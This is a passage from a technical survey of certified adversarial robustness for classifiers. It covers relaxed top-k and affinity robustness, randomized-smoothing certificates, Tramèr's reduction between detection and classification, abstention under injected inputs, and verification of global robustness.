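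With a slack of 1 for every pair of classes, four inputs give these results:

| Scores | m¹ | m² | ⊥ score, K = 1 | ⊥ score, K = 2 | Sets certified by RT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 2.5, 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | {1} |
| 4.0, 3.6, 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 | {1, 2} |
| 5.0, 3.5, 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | {1} and {1, 2} |
| 4.0, 3.6, 3.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 | none |

The proof follows the one for ordinary GloRo Nets. If m(x) is positive, then for some k, every class in Fᵏ(x) outscores every class outside it by more than an input change of size ε can remove. The same k classes therefore remain the top k at every x′ within ε of x, so Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x). The test still adds almost no computation to a prediction.

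Training also works as before. A network can satisfy RTK robustness at any of several values of k, and Leino and Fredrikson doubt that a simple hand-made loss could keep all these options open during training. The ⊥ score keeps them open because it depends on whichever k has the largest margin. On EuroSAT, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained this way rejected fewer images than standard GloRo Nets.

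An input can have several certified sets. Leino and Fredrikson define RTK VRA as the share of test inputs whose correct label is in the largest certified set of at most K classes, which makes it more lenient than ordinary VRA, even for the same network. In the third row of the table, for example, an image of class 2 would count as correct, although the network's top answer is class 1, which is wrong and also certified as stable.

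### Choosing which classes may share a set

RTK robustness limits how many classes a set contains but not which ones. In Leino and Fredrikson's random sample of certified CIFAR-100 photographs, some sets group similar classes, such as {lion, leopard}, but others group unrelated ones, such as {crab, motorcycle} and {keyboard, snake}. Affinity robustness restricts which classes can appear together. The designer chooses groups of classes in advance, called affinity sets, and every class belongs to at least one. A model is affinity robust at x if some top-k set stays the same throughout the ball and is contained in a single affinity set.

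Only the last of the three margins changes. Its maximum now covers only the values of k for which Fᵏ(x) lies within a single affinity set. A single class always does, so every locally robust input still passes. If each affinity set contains just one class, the test is the same as the standard one. With scores of 4.0, 3.6 and 1.0, the network certifies the top two classes together if they share an affinity set and otherwise rejects the input.

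Affinity sets may overlap. For EuroSAT, Leino and Fredrikson gave each class c the set {c, highway, river}, since roads and rivers run through every kind of land. "Forest" may then appear with "highway" but not with "pasture". A second version also lets "annual crop" and "permanent crop" appear together. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 non-overlapping groups of five related classes.

A later method, from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024), uses a broader label instead of a set of labels. It labels each pixel of an image by votes over noisy copies. An earlier method abstained on any pixel whose leading class did not win more than a fixed share of the votes. If that share is 75% and a pixel gets 45% for "car" and 40% for "truck", neither class passes, but their common parent "vehicle" passes with 85%. The algorithm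 chooses how broad a label to use from one batch of noisy copies and tests it on another, because using one batch for both would invalidate the statistics. Each class in the tree can have only one parent, so the overlapping EuroSAT groups would not fit. The paper's accuracy measure also gives broader labels less credit, whereas RTK VRA gives a set of five labels the same credit as a single label.

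### Certifying one label at a time

An earlier top-k certificate of a different kind uses randomized smoothing. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) computes a radius R_l for any chosen label l. The label stays among the k most probable labels for every change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below R_l, but the other members of the top k may change.

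Let p_l be the probability that the base classifier returns label l on a copy of the input with added noise of standard deviation σ. A change of size R to the input can lower p_l to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It can raise the combined probability q of t other labels to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ), so the least likely of them has a probability of at most 1/t of that bound. Label l drops out of the top k only if k other labels all reach its probability, so it stays in the top k if, for some t, the least likely of t of those labels cannot. Jia and colleagues apply this to the t least likely of the k most likely other labels and use the t that gives the largest radius. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further assumptions about the base classifier.

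Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and σ = 0.5. The top label is certified to stay first within a radius of about 0.06. The first and second labels are certified to stay in the top two within radii of about 0.32 and 0.26, respectively. The pair is therefore stable as a set up to about 0.26, roughly four times the certified radius for the top label staying first.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, Jia and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 46.6% for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. They computed the radius for each test image's true label. Leino and Fredrikson object that a classifier in use does not know the true label, so it cannot use this radius to decide whether to answer. Their objection applies to the evaluation and not to the theorem, which holds for any label. The figures measure how often the true label is certified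 to stay in the top k under attack, but they do not measure the coverage of a classifier that abstains.

Knowing the label also makes the problem easier. With the scores 4.0, 2.5 and 2.2, class 1 stays in the top two even if classes 2 and 3 swap places. A guarantee for one known label therefore becomes easier to meet as k grows, unlike a guarantee for the whole set. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) also defines top-k robustness by the correct class. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes similar certificates against attacks that alter one patch of an image. A label is certified if, for every position of the patch, fewer than k other labels could catch up with it.

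Without the true label, one can take the smallest radius among the k labels in the set. Leino and Fredrikson point out that this gives plain top-k robustness, so one would have to repeat it for each k up to K to obtain the RTK guarantee. They estimate that a simple implementation would take about a minute per image. A faster one looks possible, because one of Jia and colleagues' methods bounds the probabilities of all labels from a single batch of noisy copies, and the radii for every label and every k could be calculated from such bounds.

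The prediction procedure of Jia and colleagues can also abstain, but it does so to guard against sampling error, not to test robustness. It compares each label in the top k with the next one down and abstains unless every comparison is statistically clear. If the noisy copies of an image split evenly between "highway" and "river", the procedure abstains even for k = 2, although those are clearly the top two labels.

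### One set for the whole ball

In print, the definition of RTK robustness in *Relaxing Local Robustness* is weaker than the property that the network certifies. It reads:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies that there is a k ≤ K with Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x′).

In the definition, the choice of k comes after x′, so each perturbed input may have its own k. But the proof and the verbal explanation beside the definition use one k for the whole ball.

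The two versions can disagree when K = 2. Let the input be a single number t, let ε = 1, and let the scores be f₁ = 3, f₂ = 2.5 + t and f₃ = 2. Around t = 0, the rankings are:

| t | Ranking | F¹ | F² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 3, 2 | {1} | {1, 3} |
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | {1} | {1, 2} |
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 | {2} | {1, 2} |

Moving left leaves F¹ unchanged, and moving right leaves F² unchanged. At every point between −1 and 1, at least one of the two sets is the same as at t = 0, so the printed condition holds. But neither {1} nor {1, 2} stays unchanged over the whole interval, so the model has no stable set to return. The network correctly rejects this input, since m¹ and m² are both −0.5. The printed definition of affinity robustness has the same error. The error does not affect the theorems, which establish the stronger property, but a new certifier written from the printed formula could accept inputs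 that should fail.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that a related mistake can make a certificate false. A cascading ensemble tries several certified classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. Suppose the first classifier cannot certify an answer at x, and the second certifies class A there. That certificate covers only the second classifier, but the first may certify class B at a nearby x′. The ensemble's answer then changes within the radius it certified.

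### What the guarantee means for two inputs

For each input, an RTK network also chooses how many labels to certify, so it may certify one at x₁ and three at x₂. This is safe because all its sets come from one ranking of the classes. Leino and Fredrikson state their theorems for a single input, but a guarantee for pairs follows from them by the midpoint argument.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart, and the network accepts both after testing at radius ε/2. Let Fᵏ(x₁) and Fⁿ(x₂) be their certified label sets, with k ≤ n. The midpoint z lies within ε/2 of each input, so Fᵏ(z) = Fᵏ(x₁) and Fⁿ(z) = Fⁿ(x₂). At z, the top k classes are all among the top n. Hence Fᵏ(x₁) is contained in Fⁿ(x₂), and the two sets cannot be disjoint. When K = 1, the sets are equal, which gives back global robustness. The proof requires the same k throughout each ball, so it would fail under the printed definition.

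For example, let ε = 1, and let the scores be −t for "highway", t for "river" and −5 for "forest". A standard GloRo Net tested at radius 0.5 rejects every t from −0.5 to 0.5. An RT2 network returns {highway, river} for those inputs instead of rejecting them. It certifies "highway" alone only when t is below −0.5 and "river" alone only when t is above 0.5, so those two regions are still at least 1 apart.

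The guarantee covers only pairs of nearby inputs, not longer paths. A path of small steps can lead from one class to another without a rejection, here from {highway} through {highway, river} to {river}. This cannot happen in an ordinary globally robust model. Affinity sets limit such paths if the sets do not overlap. Two nested certified sets lie in the same affinity set, so a path on CIFAR-100 cannot leave its group of five classes without passing through a rejected input. If affinity sets overlap, a path can pass from one to the next through a class they share.

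### What an attacker can still change

An attacker may be able to choose which label in a certified set ranks first. Leino and Fredrikson suggest that this may not matter if all the labels are plausible and the attacker cannot cause arbitrary mistakes. That is reasonable for a map that marks a patch as "highway or river", but less so for a program that reads only the top label, because the attacker may then choose which label in the set the program acts on.

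An attacker can also make the set smaller. In the example above, the network returns {highway, river} at t = 0. If the attacker moves the input to t = 0.6, the network can certify "river" alone. The sets are nested, as the guarantee requires, but if the true label is "highway", the returned set no longer contains it. Testing at the full radius, 1, prevents this, as it does for single labels, because the network could then certify only {highway, river} at t = 0.6.

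Whether a swap does harm depends on the action each label leads to. Leino and Fredrikson also applied affinity sets to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft with five possible advisories: hard left, left, clear of conflict, right and hard right. Following an earlier safety property, they let each advisory share a set with its neighbours. "Left" and "clear of conflict" are neighbours, so a swap within their set could keep the aircraft flying straight when it must turn to avoid a collision. Because the sets overlap, a path of small steps could also run from "hard left" to "hard right" with no rejected input along the way.

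Confusing two classes can be harmful in only one direction, which an affinity set cannot express. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, give the example of malware detection, where calling a malicious program benign is worse than the reverse. They use a cost matrix whose entry C_jk is positive if turning an input of class j into class k does harm. Their certificate for an input of class j only has to rule out the harmful classes k. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix with noisy voting. Both papers define harmful changes by the input's true class, which a deployed classifier does not know.

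A reject rule can reverse the direction. The malware detector could require a certificate at radius ε before it answers "benign", but answer "malicious" without one. If the detector recognises the original program as malicious, no change of size ε or less can produce the answer "benign", because the certificate would require the original to be classified as benign too. An attacker could still make a benign program look malicious, which is the less harmful mistake.

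## Proofs: how much a reject option can add to robustness

Tramèr proved that, for attacks of bounded size, refusing to label an attacked input is nearly as hard as labelling it correctly if computing time is unlimited. A reject option then at most doubles the radius at which a model can withstand attacks. Other researchers have proved that, against some attackers without such a bound, only models that can abstain succeed.

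### Robust risk with detection

Let f be a classifier with a reject option, which Tramèr calls a detector. It succeeds on a test input x with true label y if it answers y at x itself and returns either y or ⊥ at every x̂ within ε of x. The robust risk with detection is the share of test inputs on which it fails:

R_det(ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ],

where d is the distance between two inputs. One minus this risk is the robust accuracy with detection. A classifier without a reject option has to return y at every x̂ in the ball, and its ordinary robust risk is the share of inputs on which it doesn't.

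Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, but rejecting a perturbed input does not, even if the perturbation is tiny and harmless. A model that rejects everything therefore has a risk of 1.

If a globally robust model classifies a clean input correctly, no change of size ε can produce a different class. Its robust accuracy with detection at ε is therefore the share of clean inputs it classifies correctly. For a GloRo Net that tests at ε/2, this share is the VRA at ε/2.

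### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose that inputs are points on a line and the clean inputs are a red point at −2 and a blue point at 2. A classifier that must label every point cannot withstand attacks of size 2 on both, because the attacker can move either one to 0. A detector that labels points below −1 red and points above 1 blue, and rejects everything else, withstands attacks of size 3, because they can move the red point no further than 1 and the blue point no further than −1.

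Tramèr's first construction turns any detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on the input x̂ and returns the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any input x′ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for x′. If it finds none, it guesses.

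To see why this works, take a clean input x on which the detector succeeds at ε, and let an attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector answers at x̂, the answer is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies in the ball and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other x′ first, but

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

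so the detector's answer at x′ must also be y. The classifier is therefore right at every x̂ within ε/2 of x, and its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. Its clean accuracy is no lower either, since it repeats every answer the detector gives.

On the line, ε is 3, and an attacker with half that budget can move the point at −2 to −0.5. The detector rejects −0.5. The classifier then searches from −2 to 1. The only accepted points in that range lie below −1, and they are all red.

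### Turning a classifier into a detector

The second construction starts from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs it on x̂ and rejects if any input within ε/2 of x̂ gets a different class. Otherwise it returns the classifier's answer.

Suppose the classifier returns the correct label y everywhere within ε/2 of x. The detector then returns y at x. If the detector returns c at some x̂ within ε of x, the classifier must return c everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so c = y. The same midpoint argument lets a GloRo Net certify at half the radius.

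Unlike the first construction, this one lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean input within ε/2 of the decision boundary.

Tramèr compares the two results to a fact about error-correcting codes. In a simple code, 000 means "no" and 111 means "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the result is neither 000 nor 111, so the receiver knows there was an error. But the receiver can correct only one flipped digit by choosing the nearer codeword. Two flips turn 000 into something like 011, which is nearer to 111. In general, a code that can detect up to s errors can correct up to s/2, rounded down. Clean inputs correspond to codewords, and the search for an accepted input corresponds to the search for the nearest codeword.

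### What the proofs assume

Both constructions search a ball for an input with some property. For a neural network this is an intractable optimisation problem, so a fast detector does not give a fast classifier. Tramèr doubts that this computational gap explains much. The constructions reuse the trained model and need no new training data, and some evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task with normally distributed inputs, robust classifiers need more data however much computation they use. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and the errors appear on new images.

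This evidence does not amount to a proof. Researchers have also built artificial tasks in which learning a robust classifier is possible but computationally hard, and the reduction cannot show that a detector would be hard to learn there too. It does transfer limits that hold regardless of computation. If no accurate classifier can be robust at ε for some task, no equally accurate detector can be robust at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but its theorem gives 2ε.)

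Computation after the input arrives can matter in other settings. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) reported that detecting attacks and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification even when attacker and defender have limited resources, but not for generative tasks, where an input has many right answers. A later version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), constructs a generative task on which a defender who computes further after seeing the input withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. It also concerns arbitrary inputs and lets the defender win by flagging a batch of attacks at an unusual rate, so Tramèr's reduction does not apply. The result does not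 settle whether slow computation would make image classifiers more robust.

The first construction also needs the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two steps of size ε/2 add up to a step of size at most ε. The sizes of some attacks don't satisfy this inequality. An adversarial patch, for example, alters one connected block of pixels, and its size is the number of pixels in the block. Two small patches can change opposite corners of an image, but a single patch that covers both changes may have to cover almost the whole image.

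The second construction needs a midpoint between two inputs. In a normed space their average is one, but Tramèr states the theorem for an arbitrary metric, where a midpoint may not exist. Let the distance between two images be the number of pixels in which they differ, and suppose two clean images with different labels differ in one pixel. A classifier that gets both right is robust at distance 1/2, because no other image is that close. No detector can be robust at distance 1, because it would have to label both images correctly, and an attacker could then change its answer by turning one image into the other. The theorem fails for this metric, but it holds for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms used in most of this research.

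### Certify-or-reject as an efficient approximation

Tramèr notes that the second construction can be made efficient by replacing its search with a sound test, such as the Lipschitz margin test. The resulting classifier rejects any input it cannot certify at ε/2. The robustness guarantee still holds because the test is sound.

The drawback is a higher rejection rate, since the test also rejects robust inputs that it fails to certify. Rejections also rise with the radius, even for a tight test. For example, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, one margin-based detector flagged 4% of clean images at a radius of 0.05 and 32% at 0.5.

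### Fourteen published detectors

The reduction gives a way to check whether reported detection results are plausible. If a CIFAR-10 detector withstands 90% of ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, then there is a (slow) classifier that withstands 90% at 4/255. A report of such a classifier would have met immediate scepticism in 2022, when the best classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79%. The detector result warrants the same scepticism, even though it may look like ordinary progress on an easier problem.

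Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported robust risk with detection, so he often bounded it by adding three rates: false alarms on clean inputs, missed attacks and ordinary errors. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. He then compared each result at ε with the best robust accuracy he knew of for ordinary classifiers at ε/2. These are some of the comparisons:

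| Detector | Dataset and norm | ε | Detector's implied accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma et al. (2018) | MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Miller et al. (2019) | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram et al. (2021) | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth et al. (2019) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu et al. (2019) | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

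For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier better than any known. The exceptions were the detectors of Roth et al. and Jha et al. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of the 12, but a couple were ahead by only two to four percentage points.

None of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and more likely the detectors were weaker than reported. Most of the papers tested a fixed set of attacks, not attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, and later researchers broke many of these defences. One MNIST result was implausible even without the theorem, because its attack radius of 8.9 exceeded the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

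### The same comparison for certified models

Certified results cannot be inflated by weak attacks. Tramèr compared a CIFAR-10 classifier certified by Zhang and colleagues in 2020 with a detector that Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter trained in 2021 with an added reject class:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Certified detector at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

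The figures agree to within two points, as they would if the reject option had only doubled the radius. Tramèr calls the detector that his theorem derives from Zhang and colleagues' classifier inefficient, and considers efficiency an advantage of the trained detector. But the 39% is a certified accuracy, so rejecting every input that the classifier's own method cannot certify at 4/255 gives 39% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. This rule needs only one certificate per input. By this measure, the specially trained detector did not improve on the simple rule.

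Tramèr cautions that the reduction is less informative about certified defences. With unlimited time, one can certify any robust classifier by checking every point in the ball, so a slow classifier with much higher certified accuracy would not be surprising. A certified detector could therefore beat the table's right-hand column by a wide margin without implying anything implausible. The close match reflects what training methods could do at the time, on one dataset and at two radii, and the theorem does not imply that it will last.

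### Attackers who move features far in random directions

The reduction works because an attacked input always lies near its clean original, where the detector gives the right label. When the attacker can move inputs far from their originals, there may be no nearby input from which to recover the label, and abstaining can help much more.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes a network's features, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes. In networks with a large Lipschitz constant, a tiny change to an image can move the features a long way. The attacker may move them any distance, but only within a random line or subspace through their original position. The attacker sees this subspace and everything about the classifier. The attack doesn't change the correct label.

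Balcan and colleagues proved that every classifier that must answer fails against this attacker, however well separated the classes are. In a ball in feature space so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre, there is at least one class that the classifier assigns to no more than half the ball. A random point in the ball therefore has a chance of about one half or more of getting a different label. The direction to that point from almost any example of the class is random, so for nearly all these examples the attacker wins with a probability of almost one half or higher.

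Their own classifier gives the label of the nearest training example, but only if that example is closer than a threshold τ. To cause a wrong answer, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example is ten times as far away as τ, about 6% of all lines in a plane come close enough, and about 0.5% in three dimensions. With n features, m training examples and a distance r to the nearest example of another class, the attacker's chance is at most

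m · (cτ/r)ⁿ⁻¹

for some constant c, which falls exponentially with n if τ is small enough compared with r.

Abstaining reduces coverage on clean inputs that are far from all training examples. Balcan and colleagues proved that only a small share of clean inputs are that far away if each class consists mostly of dense clusters. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 512 features, attacks along one random direction made a linear classifier wrong on every image. The nearest-neighbour rule with τ = 2 abstained on 3.3% of clean images and was wrong on 4.8% of images under attack. Balcan and colleagues also deleted training examples within distance 2 of another class; without this step, the error under attack was 33.4%.

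These attacks have no radius ε, so the reduction, which halves ε, does not apply to them. The permitted moves also violate the triangle inequality, since a step along one random line followed by a step along another usually ends on neither line. The result also does not support abstaining near the decision boundary. As Balcan and colleagues point out, an attacker who can move the features any distance can push them far past a linear boundary, where the margin is large. Their classifier succeeds because it abstains far from the training data, which a GloRo Net does not do. Because the attacker cannot choose the direction, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than one that covers every direction.

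### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to replace any number of test inputs with anything. The learner trains an ordinary two-class classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h and the learning algorithm, then alters a batch of n test inputs. Finally, the learner sees the whole altered batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to reject.

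It needs the whole batch because an attacker who has found one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it over and over, and the copies may look normal unless they are seen together.

The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch. Here ε is an error rate, not a radius. Rejectron rejects every input on which c and h disagree, then repeats the search on the rest. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search ends, the remaining inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. Otherwise the true labelling rule, which agrees with h on the training examples, would have been such a c.

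Rejections cost something only on the original test inputs, before the attacker replaced any. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and the original test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it rejects few of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the altered batch and the rejection rate on the original one are both at most

√(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

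Here d is the VC dimension of the set of candidate rules, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2, and with δ = 1% the bound is about 22% for 1,000 examples and 2.7% for 100,000. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the order √(d/n) for all sets of rules.

Tramèr's definition would make this task impossible. It requires an altered input to keep the original's label, so if the attacker could turn any input into any other, a detector would have to classify a clean image of a cat correctly and also reject the same image as a possible altered dog. Goldwasser and colleagues instead judge each input by its own correct label. Their method also has no fixed detector for Tramèr's reduction to search, because the decision to reject one input depends on the others in the batch.

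### Injected inputs in a stream

In 2023, Goel and colleagues introduced a model for applications in which each input needs an answer as it arrives. In each of T rounds, the learner gets either a clean input from a fixed distribution or one that an attacker chose freely, and it is never told which. It predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then sees the correct label. The correct labels all follow one rule from a known set of VC dimension d. The learner's errors are its wrong predictions on any input and its abstentions on clean inputs.

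Without abstention, an attacker can defeat a learner even on threshold rules, which label all numbers from some unknown point upwards as positive and have VC dimension 1. After each round, the threshold lies between the largest known negative number and the smallest known positive one. The attacker can always choose another input inside this gap.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a learner that handles this well if it knows the distribution of clean inputs. For thresholds with a continuous distribution, the learner tracks 1 + βp, where p is the probability that a clean input falls in the gap and β is a setting. An input in the gap splits it into two parts, and the input's label determines which part remains. The learner abstains if 1 + βp would stay above three quarters of its present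 value under either label. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the larger part.

Each wrong prediction then shrinks the quantity by at least a quarter. This quantity starts at no more than 1 + β and never drops below 1, so the learner makes at most log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. The two parts of the gap add up to p, and a short calculation shows that the learner abstains only if p is below 1/β. A clean input rarely falls in a gap that small. With β = T and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and abstains on fewer than one clean input on average, no matter how many inputs the attacker injects. For a general set of rules, the number of mistakes is of order d·log T, and the expected number of clean abstentions is at most two.

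A learner that doesn't know the distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, for some set of rules with VC dimension 1, such a learner's mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs must add up to order √T. Their attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution, and picks one at random to be the clean one. The learner cannot tell which block is clean, so each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of being on a clean input. The labels are arranged so that each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong. Whether the learner predicts or abstains, its mistakes and clean abstentions therefore total about √T over T rounds.

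Several 2026 papers give learners that work when the distribution is unknown. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. An oblivious attacker fixes all the injected inputs in advance, while an adaptive attacker can choose each one in response to the learner.

| Result | Attacker | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Blanchard, any rules of VC dimension d | Oblivious | T^(3/4) | d²·T^(3/4) |
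| Edelman and Goel, linear rules in the plane | Adaptive | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Blanchard and colleagues, any rules of VC dimension d | Oblivious | √(dT) | √(dT) |
| Montasser, arbitrary labels | Adaptive | T^(2/3) more than the best rule | T^(2/3) |

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that covers every set of rules with finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues improved this guarantee and proved that their bound is the best possible. Their learner can also trade mistakes for clean abstentions, making about T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) clean abstentions for any 0 ≤ α < 1. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) drops the assumption that the labels follow a rule in the set. His method needs a further condition on the set, which linear rules and some neural networks meet.

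These results are compatible with the reduction for much the same reason as the results for test batches. An injected input need not be near any clean input with the same label, so searching near it may find nothing useful, or an input with the wrong label. The learners withstand far more varied attacks than a certified image classifier does, but their guarantees limit the total number of mistakes in a stream and do not certify individual answers.

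## Verification of trained networks over their whole input space

A GloRo Net needs special training because its Lipschitz bound has to stay small. Alternatively, a verifier can take an existing network and prove a single statement about all pairs of nearby inputs, such as "if the network is more than 90% confident at an input, it returns the same class everywhere within ε of that input." The deployed classifier then returns ⊥ whenever its confidence is 90% or lower. It computes no certificate at run time because the proof already covers every input.

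### Why pairs of inputs are harder than single inputs

Checking local robustness at a given image involves one unknown, the altered image. Checking global robustness involves two, because the original can be any input. Computer scientists call global robustness a 2-safety property because a counterexample consists of two runs of the program. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) reduce the problem to ordinary verification by placing two copies of the network side by side, one for each input. A verifier treats the two copies as one network and searches for a pair of nearby inputs that get different classes.

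The doubled network is much harder to search. An exact verifier must consider two cases for each ReLU, depending on the sign of its input, which makes up to 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that using two copies doubles the exponent. A network with only 50 ReLUs then allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The verifier can drop any case that never occurs, but this helps less over the whole input space, because more ReLUs switch there than in a small ball around one image.

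### Three rules that exempt doubtful inputs

Any network that predicts at least two classes has nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so a robustness requirement over the whole input space has to exempt some inputs. Three published rules exempt inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. They differ in how they measure confidence and in whether the requirement applies when one input of a pair is confidently classified or only when both are.

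Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin. A network is δ-globally robust for class c if

margin of c at x ≥ δ implies that every allowed perturbation of x still gets class c.

The goal is to find, for each class, the smallest margin δ above which no allowed perturbation changes the classification. The allowed perturbations can be changes of bounded ℓ∞ size, changes in brightness or contrast, blacked-out squares, shifts or rotations. For norm-bounded changes, the Lipschitz margin test already guarantees robustness for any margin above Lε, but an exact verifier can find a smaller threshold.

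The 2024 rule of Athavale and colleagues uses the softmax confidence and a threshold τ:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ implies class(x) = class(x′).

With two classes, a confidence of τ corresponds to a margin of ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 2.20 when τ is 90%. With more classes, the confidence also depends on the scores below the top two.

Both rules restrict x′ even if the network is unsure there. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this too strict. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a dog with 95% confidence, and a small change turns the answer into "cat" with 60% confidence. If the deployer rejects everything below 80%, the wrong answer never gets out, yet the 2024 rule counts the pair as a violation. Their symmetric rule therefore requires both inputs to be confident:

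‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ implies class(x) = class(x′).

They call the older rule asymmetric. A network that satisfies the asymmetric rule also satisfies the symmetric one at the same ε and τ.

### Low confidence in the place of ⊥

Let F(x) be the network's class if its confidence exceeds τ, and ⊥ (reject) otherwise. A pair of nearby inputs violates the symmetric rule exactly when F rejects neither and assigns them different classes. The symmetric rule is therefore the global robustness of Leino and colleagues, except that F rejects inputs for low confidence rather than for lack of a certificate.

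An example by Athavale and colleagues shows how the two rules differ. The input is a number x, and the scores are x for "blue" and 0 for "red", so the network classifies positive numbers as blue. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)), which exceeds 75% when |x| is above 1.10. Confident blue and confident red inputs are therefore at least 2.20 apart, so the symmetric rule holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric rule fails because the network classifies 1.1 as blue with just over 75% confidence but classifies −0.4, which is 1.5 away, as red with 60% confidence.

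One can also fix ε = 1.5 and ask for the lowest threshold that works:

| Rule | Lowest threshold | Inputs the classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 68% | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Asymmetric | 82% | −1.5 to 1.5 |

The asymmetric rule doubles the width of the rejected band, just as testing a GloRo Net at ε instead of ε/2 does. This is partly because, if the asymmetric rule holds at ε/2, any two confident inputs at most ε apart share the class of their midpoint, so the symmetric rule holds at ε. The converse can fail. For example, if only one class ever reaches the threshold, the symmetric rule holds at every ε, even if the asymmetric rule fails at ε/2.

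As with the two test radii, only the stricter rule guarantees that an attacker cannot turn a rejected input into an accepted input of another class.

### Searching two copies of the network

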